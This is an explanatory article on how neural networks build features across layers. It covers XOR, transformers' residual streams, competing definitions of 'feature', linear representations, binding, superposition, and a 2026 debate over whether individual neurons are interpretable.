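# How neural networks build features layer by layer, and how intermediate representations relate to the final prediction

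## Networks, layers and the claim that features are built up in stages

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Training adjusts the units' numerical settings until the function gives useful outputs, such as the name of the animal in a photograph or the next word of a sentence. The units are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list, which becomes the input of the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. The usual explanation of why deep networks work is that each layer computes features (roughly, properties of the input, such as a vertical edge at a certain spot) from those of the layer before, until the answer is easy to read from the last layer. This explanation is old and intuitive, but some parts of it are much better supported than others.

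### A network as a chain of functions

Given an input x, a network computes

h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), …, hₙ = fₙ(hₙ₋₁)

and then turns hₙ into an answer. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines the depth of a network as the number of functions in the chain, with the output step included. The layers between input and output go by the name of hidden layers.

Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a non-linear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function's output is the unit's activation. A layer's activations for a given input, taken together, are its representation of that input.

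Without a non-linear step between them, stacked layers could compute nothing that a single linear layer couldn't. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) shows this with algebra. Two linear layers give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), a single linear layer with different weights. The same is true of any number of linear layers.

The output step multiplies hₙ by a matrix U to give one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, logits of 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of 0.055, 0.090, 0.0067, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.010. Softmax never changes the ranking, so the linear map before it determines which answer gets the highest probability. Because a linear map can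 only take weighted sums, earlier layers must do any more complicated sorting.

Training compares the network's final probabilities with the right answer, usually through a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that answer. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the output, to compute how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The loss has no term for what the middle layers hold, so if they come to hold orderly intermediate features, they do so because this reduces the error at the output.

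### A worked example: XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It is about the smallest problem that needs a hidden layer. According to *The XOR Problem*, a single linear unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible true-or-false functions of two inputs, all except XOR and its complement.

A linear unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs 1 if the result is above zero, so it divides the plane of inputs with a straight line. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that such a unit cannot compute XOR. Grosse and Ba give a short geometric version of the argument in *Multilayer Perceptrons*. Each side of a line is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. XOR is 1 at (0,1) and (1,0), so the segment between them would have to lie on the "1" side. It is 0 at (0,0) and (1,1),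 so the segment between those points would have to lie on the "0" side. Both segments pass through (½, ½), which cannot be on both sides.

Two hidden units are enough to get round this. Jurafsky and Martin take their weights from the deep learning textbook of Goodfellow and colleagues, and Kang, in *deep feedforward networks*, uses the same ones with a plain linear output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

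output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁, x₂ | XOR | Sums before ReLU | h₁, h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The first hidden unit outputs the number of inputs that are 1. The second is active only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. The four input pairs map to three points in the plane of h₁ and h₂, and the problem is now linearly separable because the line h₁ − 2h₂ = ½ has (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (2,1) on the other.

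ReLU changes only one number in the table, the −1 in the top row. Before that change, the points (0,−1), (1,0) and (2,1) lie on a straight line with the "1" case in the middle, so no single straight cut can separate it from the other two. ReLU moves (0,−1) to (0,0), so the three points no longer lie on a line and a straight cut can separate (1,0) from the others.

The hidden layer makes XOR easier to compute but discards some information about the input. Inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both map to (1,0), so it is impossible to tell from the hidden values which of the two inputs was on. If the four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits of information and the hidden layer carries 1.5.

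Jurafsky and Martin note that they set these weights by hand, whereas a real network has to learn them. The XOR example shows that a hidden layer can turn a problem that isn't linearly separable into one that is. Only experiments on trained networks with dozens of layers can settle whether they work by repeating this kind of transformation in stages.

### Convolutions, residual connections and transformers

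Larger networks also differ in their wiring, and the wiring affects what "building on the layer before" can mean.

The convolutional network, long the standard design for images, connects each unit only to a small patch of the layer below. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, describe its two main kinds of layer. In a convolutional layer, units at different positions share the same weights, so the layer detects the same local pattern wherever it occurs. In a pooling layer, a unit typically takes the maximum over a few neighbouring units, so a small shift of the pattern makes little difference. After several of these layers, a unit depends on a large region of the image, but only through units that each cover a smaller region. Some of the hierarchy is therefore built into the design before training starts, which somewhat weakens the evidence from these networks that large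 patterns develop from small ones.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + gₗ(hₗ). The layer therefore computes a change to the representation rather than a whole new one. If gₗ returns zeros, the representation passes through unchanged. The ResNet family of image networks is named after residual connections, which are also central to the transformer, the standard architecture for large language models.

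A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector that encodes its identity and position, and a stack of identical-looking blocks then updates that vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a block's equations, which in compressed form come to

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here aₗ is the output of attention, a weighted sum of vectors computed from the current token and earlier ones. The weights depend on how closely a "query" vector at the current position matches a "key" vector for each of those tokens. The last term, mₗ, is the output of a small two-layer network, often called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Its input is hₗ + aₗ, the stream after attention's output has been added. Each component first rescales its input, a step called layer norm. Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between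 positions.

The running vector at each position is known as the residual stream. Written out over all n blocks, its final value is a sum:

hₙ = h₀ + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + aₙ₋₁ + mₙ₋₁

After one more layer norm, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns hₙ into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The stream keeps the same length throughout (512 numbers in the original transformer), whether the model has 12 blocks or 96, so later representations cannot be richer because they are larger. Since each layer's output is added to the stream, an early layer can affect the prediction in two ways. Later layers may use its output, or the output may stay in the stream until the unembedding converts it into logits. Without residual connections, an early layer can affect the prediction only through the layers after it.

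### Where the idea came from

The idea that vision works in stages came from neurophysiology. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) studied the responses of single cells. Some, which they named simple cells, respond best to an edge at one orientation in one place. Complex cells also prefer one orientation, but they respond strongly to light and dark bands across a wide range of positions, as *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* explains. Hubel and Wiesel proposed a feedforward scheme to explain these responses. According to *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model*, a simple cell in this scheme gets its orientation preference from several cells at an earlier stage whose receptive fields line up along that orientation. Complex cells then combine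 the outputs of simple cells.

Around 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on similar lines, the neocognitron. LeCun and colleagues count it as an ancestor of the convolutional network, and trace convolutional and pooling layers directly to simple and complex cells. They note that the neocognitron lacked a procedure, such as backpropagation, for training all its layers together to produce the right answers.

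For some years after 2006, researchers literally built features one stage at a time. They trained a first layer on its own to capture structure in the data, trained a second on top of it, and only then adjusted the whole stack for the task. *Representation Learning*, a review written during this period by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), gives two reasons for wanting depth. A deep network can re-use a feature in many later computations, and depth "can potentially lead" to more abstract features, because abstract concepts can often be defined in terms of less abstract ones. By 2015, LeCun and colleagues reported that layer-by-layer pre-training was needed only for small data sets. Networks whose layers were all trained together did well without it, so any stages in their features arise during training and are no longer imposed by the training procedure.

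The 2015 review also has the best-known statement of the idea. The first layer of an image network typically detects edges, the second detects motifs made of edges, the third may assemble motifs into parts of objects, and later layers would detect whole objects. The review's wording is more tentative for the later layers. It illustrates the need for these layers with the task of telling a Samoyed, a white dog, from a white wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose on the same background may look nearly alike. The network has to ignore the large differences between the Samoyed photographs and respond to the small ones between the Samoyed and the wolf. LeCun and colleagues describe the hidden layers as distorting the input so that the last layer can separate the categories linearly.

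Part of their evidence was the practical success of a deep convolutional network, which in 2012 cut the error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 26.1% to 15.3%. They also cited a comparison between a network and monkeys shown the same pictures, in which the network's high-level units explained half the variance in the activity of random sets of 160 neurons in a late visual area of the monkeys' brains. Both results are consistent with the claim that features are built up in stages, but neither shows how one layer's features arise from another's.

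The same language is now also used for transformers. Jurafsky and Martin write that "layer by layer, we build up richer and richer contextualized representations" of the input tokens. They give the example of "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it…". The word's starting vector is the same in every sentence, and it picks up information about the chicken and the road through attention. But they also observe that the residual stream represents the current token in the early blocks and usually the next token in the highest ones, so the layers change what the stream represents as well as enriching it.

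### The account as four premises

Taken apart, the account makes four separate claims:

1. Later layers compute features out of earlier ones.
2. Representations become richer with depth, in some measurable sense.
3. A single linear map can read the answer from the last representation.
4. Earlier layers matter to the prediction because later layers use what they computed.

Each has a reading on which it is trivial and another on which it could be false.

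**Premise 1** is true of any plain chain by definition, since h₂ is a function of h₁ alone. It is informative only if we can show which earlier features form a particular feature in a later layer. If LeCun and colleagues are right, we can do this for motifs, which are formed from edges. The difficulty depends on what counts as a feature, and researchers use competing definitions.

**Premise 2** needs a measure of "richer". The most obvious one, the amount of information about the input, gives the wrong answer, because a layer computed from the previous layer alone cannot contain more of that information than the previous layer did. (A single position in a transformer can gain information from other positions through attention, but the layer as a whole cannot.) *Depth and Representation in Vision Models* (Badger, 2022) shows information being lost in an image model. Badger recorded the output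 of one layer of ResNet50 for a photograph of a dalmatian, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until that layer gave nearly the same output. Early layers yielded a near-perfect copy of the photograph. From the fourth of the network's five stages onward, the result was still recognisably a dog, but with different spots, because many different images produce almost the same activations there. Having too few activations was not the cause, since the fourth stage has over 369,000 and the image only 268,203 numbers. The comparison relies heavily on judging pictures by eye, but it is enough to rule out "richer" in the sense of "more faithful to the input".

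Bengio and colleagues distinguished between invariant and disentangled features. Invariant features discard whatever does not matter for the task, while disentangled features keep as much information as possible but separate its causes, such as an object's shape and the light falling on it. They preferred disentangling because nobody knows in advance which details a later task will need. Training a network on one task does not reward it for keeping details that only other tasks need, so its last layer could be excellent for that task and poor for others.

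**Premise 3** follows from the architecture whenever the network answers correctly, because the output step is a linear map. It remains open how cleanly the answers separate, at which layer they begin to separate, and whether they also separate for questions the network was never trained on.

Premise 4 is a causal claim, so we can test it by intervening on the network. In the XOR network, fixing h₂ at zero gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs. With the threshold still at ½, the network now computes OR. It is wrong only when both inputs are 1, which is the case h₂ detects, so the correct answer for that input clearly depends on h₂. The same experiment is harder to interpret in a residual network, because removing an early layer also removes its direct contribution to the logits. A worse prediction therefore does not by itself show that any later layer depended on what the early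 layer computed.

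## What a feature is and how it differs from a representation

Whether later layers build features out of earlier features depends on what "feature" means. Neural network researchers use the word in at least two senses, often in the same text, and this ambiguity causes some long-running disagreements about what networks contain.

### Properties and patterns

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as an abstract property of an input that matters for the task, such as whether the object in a picture is red or whether exactly one of the first and third inputs is on. It defines a representation as a pattern of activity across the units of all or part of a network, and a feature representation as the part of that pattern that one can predict from the feature's value.

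The XOR network's hidden layer has two units. h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ is 1 only when both are. "Both inputs are on" is a feature, while the pair (2, 1) is the hidden layer's representation of the input (1, 1). Knowing that both inputs are on lets you predict that h₂ is 1 and that h₁ is 2 rather than 0 or 1. The feature representation therefore includes both units, even though h₂ computes AND without h₁. Lampinen and colleagues accepted this loose link between a feature and its representation because anything stricter would have required checking cause and effect throughout training. They ran a causal check on one network afterwards.

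On this account, a network's behaviour determines whether it computes a feature. If a vision model correctly reports the shape of objects in images outside its training set, it computes shape. Two networks can therefore compute the same features and have different representations. Teaching them the same two features in a different order is enough to make their representations differ.

### Content and vehicle

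Philosophers draw the same distinction with the terms "content" and "vehicle". The content of a representation is what it is about, and the vehicle is whatever inside the system carries that content. For a map, the territory is the content and the printed lines are the vehicle. In an image network, the content might be a dog's head, and the vehicle might be the activation of one unit or a pattern across many units. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, recommends these terms to interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs.

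The essay shows that two of the field's best-known papers use "feature" both for a part of the network and for a property of the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines the image network InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. It says that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which makes a feature part of the network, but it also describes neurons "recognizing dog related features", which puts the features in the photograph. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses the word for properties to which neurons respond, such as the colour red, but at one point says the curve detectors themselves "are a feature". Chris Olah, who worked on both papers, uses both senses in quick succession in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. There, the easiest way to think of a feature is as a neuron,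 perhaps a car detector, but a feature is also "some kind of articulable property of the input".

This is usually harmless, but it matters when someone reports that a network "has a dog feature". The report could mean that the network can tell dogs from other things or that a particular unit is active when there is a dog, and each claim needs different evidence. The essay separates these into questions about content, such as whether a model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, and questions about vehicles, such as which layer holds the curve detectors and whether single neurons detect curves on their own.

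### Rival definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature without committing to one. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) list the three in an appendix to *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* and say there that the literature has no consensus.

The broadest definition of a feature is any function of the input. This includes properties that no network would use, such as whether the number of pixels brighter than the top left one is prime. The usual solution is to count only properties that people can understand, but then the definition depends on how much people have understood so far. For example, Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1 that respond to coarse patterns on one side of a patch and fine patterns on the other. The units puzzled them until they realized that the units help find the boundary of an object against an out-of-focus background. Under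 this definition, the units became features only at that point, even though the network had not changed.

Some variables may never match anything in the input. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a loop counter, which records how many times a program has repeated a step. A reader needs to know about the counter to understand the program, but it makes little sense as a property of the data the program works on.

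Many researchers instead identify features with directions in activation space, that is, with particular weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. *Zoom In* does so in its first claim. Directions are easy to work with, because one can measure how far an activation extends along a direction, or push it further. But a layer has infinitely many directions and most of them mean nothing. Counting directions can also give the wrong number of concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a transformer layer that adds information about the previous token to the current token's vector, first multiplying it by a matrix A to keep the two apart. If v is the direction for toxic text, the stream now has two directions for toxicity, v for the current token and Av for the one before. They name such duplicates echo features. (One could insist that "the previous token was toxic" is a property in its own right,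 and then there are two features after all.)

Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a stranger definition in mind, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition doesn't depend on anybody's understanding, so it includes features that nobody has thought of. But it relies on a hypothetical network with no obvious limit on its size. The DeepMind researcher's essay gives the example of a model that handles three shapes in three colours. Six features are enough, one for each shape and each colour, but a model with more room could use nine, one for each combination. A large enough network could devote a neuron to every item in its training data, and "feature" would then mean much the same as "training example".

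The last and most ambitious candidate defines features as the network's computational primitives, the variables in the algorithm it carries out. A loop counter clearly qualifies. But the definition requires a single correct description of the algorithm, and even the XOR network has two. In one, the output is the count minus twice AND. In the other, it is OR minus AND, because h₁ − h₂ equals 1 whenever at least one input is on, so the layer also holds OR. Both descriptions are exactly true of the same weights. A network may also have knowledge that no variable represents. The essay applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation to chess, where a system might move its knights legally because many small mechanisms work together, without any part of it representing the rule.

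Wattenberg and Viégas define a feature more loosely, as a unit of data that is useful for later computation. They note that some features concern the input ("red area on green background"), some an intermediate step and some the output ("open mouth"), and that one layer may hold all three kinds. This is a useful caution because most methods for labelling a unit start from the inputs that activate it. Lampinen and colleagues' definition works best for experiments because the experimenters choose the features in advance and can check whether the network computes them, but nobody has such a list of features for a large language model.

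### Weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that features correspond to directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues define a representation as linear if every feature i has its own direction Wᵢ and the activation vector is the sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where xᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. The features may be as complicated a function of the input as one likes. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, where the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands near "queen". There is also a reason to expect linearity. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in one step.

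*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that people state the hypothesis vaguely enough to cover two different claims. The weak form, which the essay regards as well supported, is that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions. The strong form is that all or nearly all of them do. Finding more linear features does little to establish the strong form, because the popular methods look for directions and so will return directions.

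People often also assume, without saying so, that a person could understand each direction in isolation. The essay calls this monosemanticity. It is a logically separate assumption, because a network could be linear throughout and still have many directions that, like loop counters, can't be understood in isolation. Some researchers hope to make AI systems safe by listing all of a model's features and checking each one. This can work only if both the strong form and monosemanticity hold.

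The phrase "linearly represented" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a weighted sum of a layer's values recovers the feature, or that the layer is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature. The first doesn't imply the second. In the XOR network, weighted sums of the two hidden numbers recover the count (h₁), AND (h₂), OR (h₁ − h₂) and XOR (h₁ − 2h₂), but it would be odd to describe the layer as a sum of four separate contributions. Likewise, reading a thousand features out of a layer doesn't show that the layer consists of those thousand parts.

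### A feature that the network computes but barely shows

If a feature representation is the part of the activity that varies with a feature, one can ask how large a part it is. Lampinen and colleagues measure this with a linear regression. Write φ(I) for the vector of activations that input I produces and f for the feature's value. They first find the matrix W that minimises the average of

‖Wf − φ(I)‖²

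on one set of inputs, and then on a fresh set they compute

R² = average of [1 − ‖Wf − φ(I)‖² / ‖φ(I)‖²]

Regressing the activations on a feature gives R², the share of the representation's variance that the feature explains. A linear probe instead predicts the feature from the activations, which can give a very different result. Suppose a layer has two units, and an easy feature switches the first between −3 and 3 while a hard feature switches the second between −1 and 1. The squared length of the activation vector is always 10. The easy feature accounts for 9 of that, for an R² of 0.9, and the hard feature accounts for 1, for an R² of 0.1. A probe would recover both features without error.

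Something like this happens in practice. Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP on lists of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1 (their sum modulo 2). The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The two features were statistically independent and, once computed, played the same role, each determining one output.

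The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one slowly, and by the end it got both right every time on new inputs. But the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the layer just before the outputs. A plot of the top two principal components (the two directions along which the activations vary most) showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, particularly while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. The network can't have needed the extra signal, because even in an untrained network, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from this layer with at least 98% accuracy.

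The gap arises partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest of the gap seems to arise because there are more ways to compute a hard feature. A network might represent the 16 specific combinations of the four inputs without ever strongly representing "odd" or "even". Counting the variance due to all these combinations closed the gap, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

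The strength of a feature's representation therefore doesn't show how much the feature matters to what the network does, and the network may still compute a feature that is absent from a plot. In a causal test, the researchers took the average difference between the layer's activity with a feature present and with it absent, and added multiples of that difference to the activations. This flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input and left its answer about the other feature unchanged, except when they pushed extremely hard along the hard feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller push, as one would expect if it takes up less room. When they kept only the top two principal components, the network's answers were still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better on the hard feature.

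The bias towards easy features has exceptions. It grew with depth in MLPs, while width had little effect, and it also favoured features that occurred more often in the training data. Colour dominated in convolutional networks trained to name the colour, texture and shape of an object, but shape dominated in ResNets on the same task, even though colour was still easier to learn. A tentative explanation is that residual connections interact with how much of the image a feature takes in, but MLPs with residual connections showed no such reversal. These results complicate the claim that representations get richer with depth, because the amount of a layer's activity devoted to a feature is a poor guide to how much the network does with it.

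### Binding: red squares and blue circles

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. If a network had one direction for each colour and shape and represented a picture by adding them up, both pictures would get the same vector, red + blue + square + circle, and no later layer could distinguish them. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate it with a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

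If any property of the input counts as a feature, the pictures don't share all their features, since only one of them contains a red square. A network could in principle have a separate direction for every combination, but it would need many more directions. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 directions if each colour and each shape has its own, and 100 if each combination does. For words and grammatical positions the number quickly becomes unmanageable, and McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that language models work this way.

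Other solutions need fewer resources. A network can multiply each item by a matrix for its position before adding, so that the ordered pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By, which generally differs from Ay + Bx. This produces echo features. Wattenberg and Viégas also describe evidence that some transformers tag related tokens with matching identifiers, as a database does. The identifiers could be practically random as long as they match. A search for meaningful directions would then miss them, even though the model depends on them to track which tokens belong together.

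An older proposal, which Paul Smolensky published in 1990, is the tensor product representation. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and likewise let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). Binding a colour to a shape means multiplying every entry of the colour by every entry of the shape, which gives a 2×2 matrix, and a picture is the sum of its matrices. The two pictures now differ:

| Picture | Top row | Bottom row | Matrix × "square" |
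|---|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | (1, 0), red |
| blue square, red circle | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | (0, 1), blue |

The last column shows how to retrieve the information. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "square" returns the colour of the square.

McCoy and colleagues, Smolensky among them, asked whether ordinary networks arrive at such a scheme without anyone building it in. They describe a structure as a set of fillers (the items) in roles (their positions), such as "cats" in the role of subject. Their formula for the whole is

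W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

where ⊗ is the multiplication just described and W and b reshape the result into a vector of the right size. For a given network, they fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula reproduces the network's own internal vectors as closely as possible. Then they replace the network's vector with the formula's and see whether the output is still right.

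The researchers began with small networks that do tasks such as reversing a list of letters, then moved on to seven large language models. The replacement changed the networks' behaviour little or not at all. They tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could also edit a network's internal representation of a sentence. When the input was "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's, and the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

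The researchers choose which fillers and roles to try, so a good fit shows that their scheme is enough to reproduce the behaviour on these tasks, but another scheme might do as well. The roles were also fairly obvious in all four domains. Still, the editing experiment is causal evidence, and another test provides direct evidence against separate directions for every combination. The researchers fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" appeared but was never the subject, and the formula correctly handled sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If every pairing of word and role had its own unrelated direction, the other pairings would provide no information about the missing one.

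The result is consistent with the idea that representations are sums. Because W is linear, the formula is a sum with one vector for each filler in its role. But these vectors share a structure that a flat list of features would leave out.

### Superposition: more features than neurons

A layer that represents its input as a sum of feature directions can have only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than this by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, of which a high-dimensional space has far more. Each active feature then looks a little like many others being slightly active. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and it is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

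The smallest case has two features and one neuron. The neuron stores h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the recovered values are 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. Recovery is also exact if only x₂ is present. When both are present, at 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the network recovers 0.5 and 0, both wrong. But if each feature is independently present in one input out of a hundred, both are present in only one out of ten thousand. Without ReLU, recovery would fail even with one feature present, because when x₁ was 0.8 and x₂ was 0, the recovered value of x₂ would be −0.8.

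Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind, with a layer of 5 neurons, on made-up data with 20 features of decreasing importance. A linear version always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with ReLU did the same when features were common, but as they became sparser, it began to store extra ones, at first in opposite pairs like the two above and then in more elaborate arrangements. This shows that training can produce superposition. However, Elhage and colleagues supplied the features, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

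People suspected superposition in real networks because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The simplest is rotation. With two neurons and two features, one feature can raise both neurons' activations equally, while the other raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Both neurons then respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the features' directions are at right angles.

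If superposition is widespread, single neurons are the wrong thing to study. For several years, most interpretability researchers drew that conclusion and turned to sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that express a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a very large learned set, in the hope that each direction stands for one feature.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

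*Zoom In* gave two well-known examples. The first was a neuron in InceptionV1, number 55 in layer 4e, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues insisted that this was "not some subtle shared feature". The second was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the feature in spare capacity.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew both. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that if the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, later neurons would have to read that combination back out, and none do. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the required kind. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* on the Chinese site Leiphone, gives the new readings. The "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and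 have two matching sides. They had looked like dog neurons because researchers generated images to activate them as strongly as possible, and the training data contained so many dogs that the images came out as dogs. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face and jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, and round things push its activation below zero.

The distinction between content and vehicle helps here because the disagreement is about content, specifically whether "V shape" is one property or a convenient name for a mixture. Nobody disputes the vehicle, meaning which unit it is and what its weights are. The fireboat is decent evidence for a single property, since nobody would have predicted it from the list "cats and cars".

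Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1. The essay's main result is that this changes with architectural improvements that later networks have adopted. With the size and training data unchanged, Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This held for versions of the network across a 300-fold range in size. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things, with a single car neuron where a larger network has many for particular kinds of car. That counts against superposition as an account of this network. It is also a problem for defining features as whatever a large enough network would have a neuron for, because the list changes with the size.

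In a harsher test, Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable but had broader roles. One neuron that detected curves and rings replaced ten that detected curves at different angles. This result is less decisive than it sounds because layer 3b detects simple shapes that occur in most photographs, and Elhage and colleagues' toy networks didn't use superposition for common features either. The small versions of the whole network are a better test because the whole network also has to detect specific objects, which are rare.

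The essay's figures for language models are rougher. Many neurons in these models can take negative values, so Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative sides, called poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to "recursive generalization", in which, during training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis, and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

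A more systematic companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, from which a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That figure is less impressive because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, a model used only the description to simulate a neuron's activity token by token, and the simulated activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely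 polysemantic.

Other groups had also been returning to neurons as the unit of analysis. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, focused more on what neurons add to the residual stream than on what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the same thing each time. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Much of the reported polysemanticity may therefore come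 from labelling output features by their inputs.

Not everyone agrees. For the older image network AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons, though Lampinen and colleagues' plots are a reason to be careful with principal components too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published at the end of November, is a more direct reply to Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work. It used the same 2.9% allowance and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. In every family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, the share of neurons kept fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number of neurons kept increased.

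| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

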